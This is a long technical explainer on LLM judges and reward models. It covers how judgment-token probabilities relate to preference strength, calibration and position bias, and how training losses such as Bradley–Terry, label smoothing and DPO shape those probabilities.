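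The soft fit, which uses the sizes of a judge's preferences, often didn't improve the ranking. On each dataset, the hard fit agreed better with human scores for six of the eight judges. On SummEval, the hard fit's advantage was at most 0.03 in rank correlation. On Topical-Chat, the soft fit was considerably worse for Mistral-7B, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.48 for the hard fit. But when the researchers pooled all eight judges, the soft fit agreed better with human scores on both datasets (0.49 against 0.47 on SummEval). The sizes therefore contain information about quality, but a single judge's errors can outweigh it.

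Qian and colleagues also counted cycles among triples of responses. When the judges assessed how engaging the Topical-Chat replies were, the average rate was 0.44, compared with the 0.25 that coin flips would produce. Position bias probably inflates this figure. With six replies and one verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples can form a cycle, a rate of 0.40. The paper's formula can give a higher rate only if some verdicts change with the order of the replies, in which case it can count the same triple twice.

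Judges look much more consistent when their probabilities are first averaged over both orders. On MT-Bench, without reasoning, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that Llama-3.1-8B violated transitivity in 21.8% of triples when they used its letters and in 2.3% when they used its order-averaged probabilities. GPT-4o's rates were 2.2% and 0.3%. These counts include chains broken by a tie, which are common when only the letters are used. So these judges have a mostly coherent order of preference, which is the least that the strength reading requires. Neither study reports how close chained probabilities come to the predicted 0.94.

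### What BT-sigma estimates

To combine judges of unequal quality without human labels, Qian and colleagues add one parameter per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. In their model, BT-sigma, the probability that judge k prefers response i to response j is

P_k(i beats j) = σ((s_i − s_j) / τ_k)

All judges share the scores s, but each judge k has its own τ_k (σ_k in the paper). The fitting procedure chooses the scores and τ values together so that the model's probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. For a score gap of 2, the model gives a probability of 0.88 for a judge with τ = 1 and 0.62 for one with τ = 4.

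The estimate reflects reliability because no set of scores can match contradictory probabilities. The best fit for an inconsistent judge is a large τ, which predicts probabilities near 0.5 and gives that judge less influence on the scores. Across the eight judges, 1/τ correlated with freedom from cycles at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat, and less strongly with agreement with human scores, at 0.72 and 0.67. Eight judges is a small sample for estimating these correlations. The combined ranking improved by about 0.01 over the soft fit on both datasets.

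Judges can be consistent without being accurate, and the paper acknowledges that if most judges shared a preference for long responses, they would keep their influence. The parameter τ also depends on both how reliable a judge is and how extreme its probabilities are. Running a perfectly consistent judge at temperature 0.5 would double its log-odds and halve its τ, which would give it more influence even though its verdicts stayed the same.

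If the probability is read as preference strength, the same value from different judges can correspond to different score gaps. With only one judge, the data can't separate τ from the scores, so the judge's log-odds can at best rank the gaps or give their ratios.

### Asking people how much better

Researchers can also measure strength directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared most pairs, choosing between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. They could not declare a tie but could reject both responses as invalid. In the example of the misspelled word, annotators using such a scale can all agree that the original is slightly better.

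People find it hard to agree on the strength of a preference. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings and 0.878 after they kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread ratings or an average near zero, though selecting similar ratings almost guarantees higher agreement.

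The averaged ratings still appear to reflect real differences between responses. They had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness scores, and in 93.4% of strong preferences those scores differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale. The two measurements aren't independent, because annotators scored both responses just before comparing them. Comparing the responses also revealed finer differences, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent winner.

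Labels such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are ordinal. They have an order but no fixed spacing, so turning them into numbers means choosing the spacing. One version of the margin in *Llama 2* (2023) used 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. This improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference but pushed the scores towards two extremes. A model trained with information about strength can therefore still produce scores that reflect strength poorly.

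Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared that approach with multiplying the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. This weighting makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a pair with the weakest preference, but it doesn't require the model to produce any particular gap. When trained from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, the weighted version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the margin version and the version without strength information both scored 91.5. RewardBench tests only whether the model picks the right response, so the result shows that strength labels can help training, but it doesn't show that the model learned to measure strength.

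### Giving each response a distribution

Other work changes the model's output instead of the labels it learns from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, train a pointwise grader that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which they read from the digit tokens. The probability that A beats B is then the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's:

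P(A beats B) = Σ_i p_A(i) × Σ_{j<i} p_B(j)

A response can have the same probability of winning whether its average margin is small or large. Suppose B gets a 5 for certain, while A gets a 6 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2. A wins with probability 0.8, and its mean rating is 0.6 points higher than B's. If the 6 were a 9, A would still win with probability 0.8, but its mean rating would be 3 points higher. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this difference. Chen and colleagues show that it is the special case in which every response's distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape and only the location varies, so the win probability determines the gap between the means.

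A distribution of scores can't by itself show whether the model is uncertain or annotators disagree. Its width has been presented as a measure of uncertainty, and several peaks as a possible sign of disagreement, but either can produce the same shape. A response that half the readers love and half hate would have peaks at 1 and 9. So would a proof that deserves a 9 if it is valid and a 1 if it is not, when the model can't tell which.

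Training only on which response won doesn't teach the model how far apart two responses should be either. The paper's analysis shows that the objective keeps pushing the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, whether the rejected response has a misspelling or is disastrous. The researchers therefore add labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which correspond to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 good and 100 bad responses chosen by experts. The model rated most good responses above 5 and most bad ones below 5 even without these labels, and adding them moved its ratings into the intended ranges.

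### Judges and divided readers

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about which response is better. They studied two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (which HelpSteer2-Preference builds on). Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where they expressed only ties or slight preferences. After manually analyzing samples, the researchers attributed most of these disagreements to differences in taste and unclear prompts rather than to mistakes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, so it would be quite ordinary for annotators to disagree about the two blue-sky explanations.

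They then gave such pairs to a language model judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner.

| Annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagree about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagree, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people saw no difference, but it named one at least as often on the most divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. This comparison counts only verdicts, so the judge may still have been less sure about the divided pairs. For Bradley–Terry reward models, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probability close to 0.5 identifies a divided pair. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a probability closer to 0.5 than a randomly chosen agreed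 pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when they learned from every annotator's label.

The reward models with a separate mean and variance for each response did better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy. A model that predicted the distribution of annotators' scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Models can learn something about human disagreement if their training data include it and their outputs can represent it, but even these models are weak at detecting it.

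Judges without such training do little better. Wang, Zhang and Choi used 961 MT-Bench comparisons, each with several human votes, to test whether the judge's distribution was wider where people disagreed more. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the format and whether the model reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when it scored the responses, but showed no correlation when it chose between them directly.

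They also measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. When GPT-4o chose without reasoning, its full distribution was 0.203 away from the human votes on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the distribution with its single most likely option increased the distance only to 0.226. The distribution helped more with people's helpfulness ratings of individual responses, where the distance was 0.188 with the full distribution and 0.218 with the most likely option.

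On HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response, both judges had severe position bias, the width of their distributions was unrelated to disagreement among annotators, and their full distributions matched human opinion worse than a single fixed answer did. Both judges are 2024 models that were not trained to predict the spread of opinion, so newer or specially trained judges may do better. But unless it has been checked, an ordinary judge's probability can't be assumed to match the share of people who would choose A.

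### Why the strength reading often works

The case for reading the probability as strength is that larger gaps are usually easier to judge. Pairs of near-copies where one has an obvious flaw are unusual, and so are pairs of unverifiable proofs. In an ordinary collection, most pairs differ in many ways and the noise varies less than the gaps do, so a higher probability tends to mean a bigger difference.

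Some of the evidence above fits this. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner much less often when people called a pair a tie. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on majority labels gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them saw a tie. Because these results are averages over many pairs, they support averaging the probability over many pairs too, for instance to estimate which of two sets of pairs has the larger typical gap. They give much less reason to trust the probability on a single pair.

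They also don't separate strength from agreement, because pairs with a clear winner differ from ties in both. Data like HelpSteer2-Preference could help separate them. Among pairs where every annotator chose the same response, a judge that measures strength should have higher log-odds when the annotators called it "much better" than when they called it "slightly better". But confidence could also produce that result, since big differences are easier to see. To separate strength from confidence, a test would need to compare pairs where the worse response has a small, obvious flaw with pairs where it has a large flaw that is hard to find. If the judge's log-odds are higher for the small, obvious flaws, they track how easy the verdict is rather than how much better the winner is.

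## Training a model to predict the judgment token

Without preference training, a language model's probability for "A" reflects how text tends to continue after similar prompts. Fine-tuning on preference labels trains the model to raise the probability of the correct letter for each labelled pair. What the probability then measures depends on the loss and the labels.

### The loss and its minimum

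The loss for one example is minus the log-probability of the correct judgment token:

L = −log π(correct letter | prompt, first response, second response)

Mahan and colleagues describe this as using the language model as a classifier trained by next-token prediction. If the label marks the short explanation of the blue sky as preferred, the correct letter is "A" when it comes first and "B" when it comes second.

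The training data should contain each pair in both orders. If the preferred response always came first, the model could bring the loss to zero by answering "A" every time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used both orders of 21,000 pairs of stories, which gave 42,000 training examples. When both orders are included, the label follows the response and not its position, so position bias raises the loss. Under the constant-bonus model, log-odds of s + b in one order and s − b in the other give a higher average loss than log-odds of s in both.

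The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so the loss for a correct "A" has two parts:

−log p_A = −log σ(z_A − z_B) − log(p_A + p_B)

The σ term depends only on the judgment-token probability. The other term penalises probability on tokens that aren't verdicts, and it is nearly zero once the model has learned to answer with a letter.

Now take all the comparisons that look the same to the model as the sky example, and let q be the share of them whose label favours the short answer. If the model gives the short answer a probability of p, its expected loss is

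L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, and the loss rises on either side, so in principle training pushes the model toward calibrated probabilities. With q = 0.73, the average loss is 0.58 for a prediction of 0.73, 0.69 for 0.5, and 1.25 for 0.99.

The frequency q refers to the training labels. If each label is one reader's choice, q is the share of readers who would choose the short answer, whereas labels decided by majority vote push q closer to 0 or 1. Raychev and colleagues trained their smaller judges on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge, so q is how often the large judge would name a response. Its verdict on a given pair hardly varies, so a smaller judge that imitated it perfectly would give probabilities near 0 or 1 even on stories that divide readers.

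A small change to the loss can move its minimum. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to give its verdict as the first token. It adds the penalty on stray tokens as a separate term, but its main term is −log σ(p_w − p_l), which uses the probabilities of the winning and losing letters in place of the usual logits. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the sigmoid can't exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.731. If the two letters share all the probability, the expected loss is lowest at p = 0.70 when q = 0.6, and at p = 0.997 when q = 0.73. For any higher q, it is lowest at exactly p = 1. The minimum still gives the right winner the higher probability, but it is badly overconfident.

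### Hard labels and repeated passes

Most preference datasets have one hard label per pair, so the training loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1. If p is the probability the model gives the winner, the slope of the loss with respect to the winner's log-odds is −(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The model's probabilities stay moderate only while it can't tell apart similar pairs that have different labels. For example, 100 pairs might look alike to the model, with 73 labelled in favour of the shorter response. On the first pass through the data every pair is new, so the best prediction for each is a 0.73 probability that the shorter response is preferred, which gives an average loss of 0.58. On later passes the model can recognise individual pairs and recall their labels, which brings the loss close to zero.

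Memorising the training pairs can make a judge overconfident on new pairs, because the same weights produce the log-odds for both. For example, a judge that gives every verdict the same confidence has the lowest training loss when that confidence equals its accuracy on the training pairs. If repeated passes over the training data raise this accuracy to 99% while accuracy on new pairs stays at 80%, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.99, which is far too high for new pairs.

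Developers therefore often stop after one pass over the data, as Wang and colleagues did in each training stage of *GRAM*. This removes most of the model's opportunity to memorise labels, although a dataset can reuse a prompt or a response in several pairs. If several annotators have labelled each pair, keeping every vote as a separate example helps more directly, because each pair then has its own preference frequency between 0 and 1.

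### What changes from the Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar reward model minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. If we ignore any probability on tokens other than the two letters, the judgment-token loss is −log σ(z_w − z_l), where z_w and z_l are the logits of the winning and losing letters. The two losses have the same form, so hard labels push the difference inside σ in the same way for both kinds of model. The models differ in how they produce that difference.

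A scalar model calculates the probability that one response is preferred to another from the difference between two scores, each computed from one response. Eight responses to a prompt have 28 pairwise probabilities, which the scalar model must fit with only seven independent score differences. If 80% of labels favour A over B, 80% favour B over C and 80% favour C over A, a scalar model minimises its average loss, at 0.69, by scoring all three equally and predicting 0.5 for every pair. A generative model can predict 0.8 for each of these preferences, which reduces the average loss to 0.50. Mahan and colleagues call their approach strictly more general because it assumes neither a score for each response nor a particular formula for the probability.

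That generality also allows errors that a scalar model can't make, such as preference cycles that the labels don't contain. Swapping the responses in a scalar model turns r_A − r_B into r_B − r_A, so the probabilities from the two orders always agree. A generative judge has to learn this symmetry from examples and may learn it imperfectly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the inability to represent ties as a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model, and a judge that can only choose between two letters can't declare a tie either.

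Comparing responses also takes more compute than scoring them. A scalar model ranks eight responses with eight evaluations. Comparing every pair takes 28 queries, or 20 with a scheduling scheme in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), and showing each pair in both orders doubles either number. GRAM avoids most of these queries by comparing seven of the responses with the eighth, but the scores depend on which response is used as the reference.

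A generative preference model may be more accurate than a scalar model because it reads both responses together and because it keeps the language model's own output layer, whereas a scalar model starts with a randomly initialised one. The output layer may matter more, because when Ye and colleagues gave a scalar model both responses, its accuracy didn't improve. They argue that a good judge needs knowledge from pretraining that no preference dataset contains, so training should keep the parameters close to their original values. They assume this in their derivation and didn't measure it, but some results below are consistent with it.

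### The verdict-only judge of Mahan and colleagues

Mahan and colleagues made one of the earlier direct comparisons in 2024. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a verdict-only judge, a Bradley–Terry model and PairRM (an existing model that ranks responses in pairs) on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general-purpose pairs with AI-generated preferences.

Without training, the verdict-only judge was right on 52.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, hardly better than chance. After training, it reached about 73–74%, as did the Bradley–Terry model and PairRM. Part of the 21-point gain may come from removing position bias rather than judging quality better. Wang, Zhang and Choi raised the same language model's accuracy on RewardBench by almost 10 points just by averaging over the two response orders.

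None of the models had been trained on RewardBench's pairs, so the benchmark tested how well they generalise. The verdict-only judge improved from 60.6% to 78.9% and beat both the Bradley–Terry model and PairRM. This fits the argument for keeping the output layer, although the generative judge also differed from the Bradley–Terry model because it took both responses as input together.

The advantage depended on the training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, all three models scored about 94%. On RewardBench's reasoning category, which seems closely related, the verdict-only judge fell to 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance. The untrained language model scored 76.6% when it could reason first, so a developer would have done better to prompt it than to use either trained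 model. (A version that learned to reason before its verdict did transfer well.)

Such a failure can make the probability unreliable as well as the verdict. A judge with 94% accuracy on its training domain should have an average confidence of about 0.94 there. If its confidence stayed the same on the RewardBench reasoning pairs, it would exceed the accuracy on those pairs by 23 percentage points. The study compared only accuracies, so it is unknown whether confidence also fell.

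### GRAM and label smoothing

GRAM adds a stage before the preference labels come in. In that stage, the model sees a prompt and learns to write two responses to it, one after the other, by minimising

−log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

Here x is the prompt and y_a and y_b are the responses. No one has to label the better response, so developers can generate this data cheaply. Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and ignored its labels. The idea is that a model has to learn what answers to a prompt look like, and how two of them relate, before it can compare them well. The second stage trains the model on labelled pairs to predict the letter of the better response.

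In this second stage the researchers use label smoothing, which replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the target is 0.9 for the winning letter and 0.1 for the losing one. If p is the winner's probability and d its log-odds, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

Since log(1 − p) = log p − d, this simplifies to

L = −log σ(d) + ε d

The first term has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the winner's lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that label smoothing amounts to optimising a regularised Bradley–Terry loss, which links generative and scalar reward models. This link is only in the form of the loss and doesn't turn the letters' logits into scores for the two responses.

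The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to d is p − (1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, training raises the winner's probability p when it is below 0.9 and lowers it when it is above 0.9. Even a memorised pair therefore settles at 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2, which prevents the probabilities from drifting towards 0 and 1.

This protection distorts the probabilities of pairs whose labels are uncertain. If a share q of the labels favours a response, the loss is now lowest at

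p = ε + (1 − 2ε) q

| Label frequency q | Best prediction, ε = 0 | Best prediction, ε = 0.1 | Log-odds, ε = 0 | Log-odds, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.73 | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

A model that reached this minimum would be underconfident. Developers could correct this by solving the formula for q, but only if the model is at the minimum, and a model that has also memorised some labels is not. Smoothing causes a bigger problem for anyone who reads the log-odds as preference strength. As the bottom rows show, it shrinks the difference in log-odds between a 99% and a 99.9% preference from 2.3 to less than 0.1, so clear preferences all look about equally strong.

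Wang and colleagues chose ε based on accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 71.9% with ε = 0.01 on Unified-Feedback, and at 85.1% with ε = 0.1 on RewardBench, which the model hadn't trained on. It fell on both when ε rose above these values. The table compares models that the researchers trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same preference data. The models also hadn't trained on HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless responses.

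| Model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar, also trained to generate text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Verdict-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Verdict-only with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain verdict-only model does worse than the plain scalar model on familiar data and better on new data, much as Mahan and colleagues found with UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting a letter from a long prompt with two responses is harder and noisier, which makes overfitting less likely. The second row suggests that the advantage on new data comes from pretraining knowledge instead, since the scalar model improved on all three tests when it also kept training on text generation. Both explanations may be right.

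The unlabelled stage contributes more to GRAM's lead than label smoothing does. Removing that stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while removing label smoothing from a 3-billion-parameter version lowered it by 1.5. The unlabelled stage also reduces the need for labels. After further training on 3,000 labelled summaries, GRAM judged summaries with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model that learned from all 92,000.

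### Con-J: learning from right and wrong judgments

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye and colleagues trained a judge called Con-J on whole written judgments, each with a rationale and a verdict. They started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses. Since all eight may favour the same response, they also told the model which response was better, once truthfully and once falsely, to get a judgment in favour of each. They then used the human label to pair correct judgments with incorrect ones and trained the model with DPO to prefer the correct ones.

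Training the model to imitate only the correct judgments barely improved its accuracy, which rose from 53.6% to 54.6% on creative writing, from 63.4% to 64.2% on maths and from 61.7% to 63.5% on code. The researchers attribute this to correct and incorrect judgments sharing most of their wording. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" differs from its opposite in only two numbers, so most of the imitation loss comes from words that don't affect the verdict. Verdict-only training avoids this problem because its only target is the verdict letter.

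Con-J trained with DPO reached 72.4%, 85.0% and 70.1%. It beat the pointwise scalar model trained on the same data by 3.0, 0.2 and 0.7 points, but only the difference on creative writing was statistically significant.

DPO doesn't have its minimum at the label frequency. To see why, imagine judgments that consist of the letter alone. The loss is then −log σ(η(d − d₀)), where d is the log-odds of the correct letter, d₀ its log-odds before training, and η the constant that the DPO formula earlier called β. In expectation, it is lowest at

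d = d₀ + log(q / (1 − q)) / η

With η = 1 and d₀ = 0, this gives the label frequency. With η = 0.1, a common choice in DPO, a label frequency of 0.73 adds about 10 to the original log-odds, so a judge that began undecided would end up with a probability of 0.99995. Con-J's judgments are longer than one letter, so the formula doesn't give its exact probabilities, but it shows that a judge trained with DPO can be far more confident than its labels justify.

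Ye and colleagues also tested what judges learn from biased data. They rewrote some of the maths training pairs so that the correct answers were wordier than the wrong ones or formatted differently, and reversed the pattern in one of the test sets. A version of Con-J without rationales did about as well as the full version on ordinary test pairs. On the reversed pairs, it did clearly worse than the full version once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the wordiness bias.

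A preference label doesn't show which quality decided it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this weakness to Bradley–Terry training, but it applies equally to training a model to predict a single letter. When every training pair had the bias, all the models exceeded 99% accuracy on the training data. A judge that reached this accuracy by rewarding length could be perfectly calibrated on similar data, but its log-odds would still measure length.

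### Comparisons from 2026

Newer language models are much better judges even before they are trained on verdicts. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this training still improves Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model. Besides RewardBench, it used RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and is unaffected by differences in style, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively correct answers.

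| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.9 | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Trained on verdicts | 90.6 | 72.7 | 64.8 |

The untrained model scored higher on RewardBench than Mahan and colleagues' trained judge. Training added almost 9 points there but only about 2 on the harder benchmarks, so learning to predict the letter apparently helps little on pairs that require careful checking.

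Scalar models remain competitive when they have enough data. Wu and colleagues trained their verdict-only judge from Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples and compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same language model with 20 million annotations. The scalar model led by 93.7% to 87.5% on RewardBench, 82.6% to 80.3% on RM-Bench and 73.4% to 65.1% on JudgeBench. This comparison can't settle which form is better, because the scalar model had a thousand times as much data. In addition, according to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), RM-Bench scores from pairwise judging aren't directly comparable with those of scalar models. GRAM's 2025 comparison is therefore still more informative, since it used the same base model and the same preference data for both forms.

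None of these comparisons includes calibration error alongside accuracy, although *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking both for any reward model that learns from comparisons. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* rewards its generative judge for "calibration", but by this it means how close the judge's ratings are to target ratings, not whether its probabilities match observed frequencies.

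Zhu and colleagues plot Qwen3-14B's accuracy against the size of its log-odds, which is the nearest thing to a calibration result. Accuracy rises steadily with the log-odds on three training datasets, covering general preferences, code and maths, so the log-odds help to separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones. But a calibrated judge would also be right 88% of the time at log-odds of 2 and 95% at 3. A rising curve doesn't establish this, because it would still rise if every log-odds value were doubled.

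## What reasoning before the verdict does to the probability

All the verdict-only judges above name the winner in their first token. Many others first write a chain of thought in which they compare the responses or solve the problem themselves. This can improve the verdict, but it makes the probability of the final letter much less informative.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Suppose the judge reasons about the two blue-sky explanations and ends with "a ten-year-old would follow the short answer more easily, so it is better". The next token is then almost certain to be "A", the label for the short answer. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning identifies the better answer, and hardly depends on how likely the judge was to reach that conclusion.

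The judge's overall probability is an average over every chain it might write:

P(A | x) = Σ_r π(r | x) × π(A | x, r)

Here x is the filled template, π(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes chain r, and π(A | x, r) is the judgment-token probability after that chain.

Suppose the judge writes ten chains, of which seven end with a probability of 0.99 for A and three with 0.01. The average is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.70, yet every chain looks certain. A developer who reads one chain gets log-odds of 4.6 in favour of one answer or the other, while the log-odds of the average are only about 0.8. A letter drawn from this judge has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.21. About 0.20 of that comes from differences between chains and only 0.01 from doubt that remains at the end of a chain, so a single chain does not show about 95% of the uncertainty. Anthropic found such near-certain labels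 in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI and clamped them to a middle range before training on them.

The average has to be of probabilities, not log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of the ten chains would give 1.8, or a probability of 0.86. If the chains ended at 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the same method would give 0.94, although the judge would still choose A about seven times in ten. A developer who wants to remove position bias by averaging log-odds should therefore first average the chains' probabilities within each order, then convert the two results to log-odds and average those.

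### Sampling, voting and their cost

In practice, developers sample some chains and either average the final probabilities or count the verdicts. For this judge, a vote over 32 chains has the same standard error as before, about 0.08. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 525 chains.

Averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes barely helps here, because a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 is almost the same as a vote of 1 or 0. It helps more when the probabilities are less extreme. If seven of ten chains ended at 0.80 and three at 0.47, the average would again be 0.70, but its standard error with 32 chains would be only 0.03.

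Votes are least informative about strong preferences. A judge with an overall probability of 0.95 produces 32 identical verdicts 19% of the time, so a unanimous vote can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.999. The log-odds of a unanimous vote are infinite, so they can't measure strength unless the developer adds a correction. The vote share also depends on the sampling temperature, and at a temperature of zero the vote is always unanimous because every chain is the same.

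Reasoning chains also require many more tokens. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges whose reasoning settled at around 500 tokens per comparison. At that length, sampling 32 chains in each of the two orders takes about 32,000 tokens, while a verdict-only judge needs two.

### How much the distribution narrows

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of the judgment distribution with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. They placed the options on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard deviation of 0 means one option has all the probability, and 0.5 means an even split between two options. The table shows the average standard deviation for a plain choice between two responses.

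| Judge and benchmark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

For a single pair, a standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of 0.996 for the favoured letter, and a standard deviation of 0.002 corresponds to 0.999996. GPT-4o's distributions were therefore narrow even without reasoning, and reasoning removed most of the remaining spread. Llama's distributions remained much wider. The spread also fell in all eight comparisons where the judges graded responses instead of choosing between them.

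The study calls this sharpening and attributes it to the judge's commitment to one line of reasoning. But it used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step and so produces one chain per prompt. The results therefore can't show whether the probability averaged over many chains sharpened too. Testing that would require sampling many chains for each pair, which the researchers list among the things they didn't try. Some sharpening would be legitimate, for instance when the reasoning uncovers the error in a flawed proof.

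Sharpening also makes position bias harder to correct. Without reasoning, a response may get a probability of 0.993 in one order and 0.269 in the other, and the average, 0.631, still favours it. If a reasoning judge's verdict changes with the order, the probabilities are more like 0.99 and 0.01, which average to 0.50. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning made severe position bias more common. For GPT-4o's pairwise choices, the squared error was always lowest without reasoning.

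### When reasoning improves accuracy

Narrower distributions would be acceptable if reasoning improved the verdicts. On RewardBench, whether it did depended on the judge and the format. The percentages below use the average of the distribution rather than its most likely option.

| Judge | Choosing, with reasoning | Choosing, without | Grading one response, with reasoning | Grading one response, without |
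|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Reasoning helped the three small judges choose between two responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses at once is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution. Llama's gain came mostly from maths and code, where its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 93.0% to 90.5%.

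Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning comes from ignoring the judgment-token probabilities. Reasoning raises Llama's accuracy from 58.9% to 68.9% when only the letter it outputs is counted. But averaging the probabilities over both orders of the responses gives 68.6% without reasoning, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

Reasoning lowered accuracy when the judges graded one response at a time. Averaged over the four judges, leaving it out improved accuracy by 6.5 points when the researchers compared mean grades, but by only 1.4 points when they compared the most likely grades. This fits the sharpening explanation, since most of the loss came from the part of the distribution that the most likely grade leaves out. Asking a judge to grade both responses in one prompt was a substitute for reasoning that took little computation. Prometheus-2-7B scored 70.8% that way without a chain of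 thought, compared with 48.8% when it only named the winner.

These results come from 2024 models, tested with one prompt per format. Prometheus-2-7B is a specialised evaluator, and the other three are general-purpose models. Training a model to reason about preferences can change the quality of its reasoning chains and how often they lead to different verdicts.

### The reasoning judges of Mahan and colleagues

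In 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained reasoning versions of their Llama-3.1-8B judge. In the simplest, STaR-SFT, the process runs over several rounds: the model writes judgments, the researchers keep those whose verdict matches the label, and the model learns to imitate them. STaR-DPO also uses the judgments with the wrong verdict and applies DPO to make the correct ones more likely, much as Con-J does. In STaR-Rationalizer, a model is given the label and writes a justification for it, and the judge learns to imitate these justifications.

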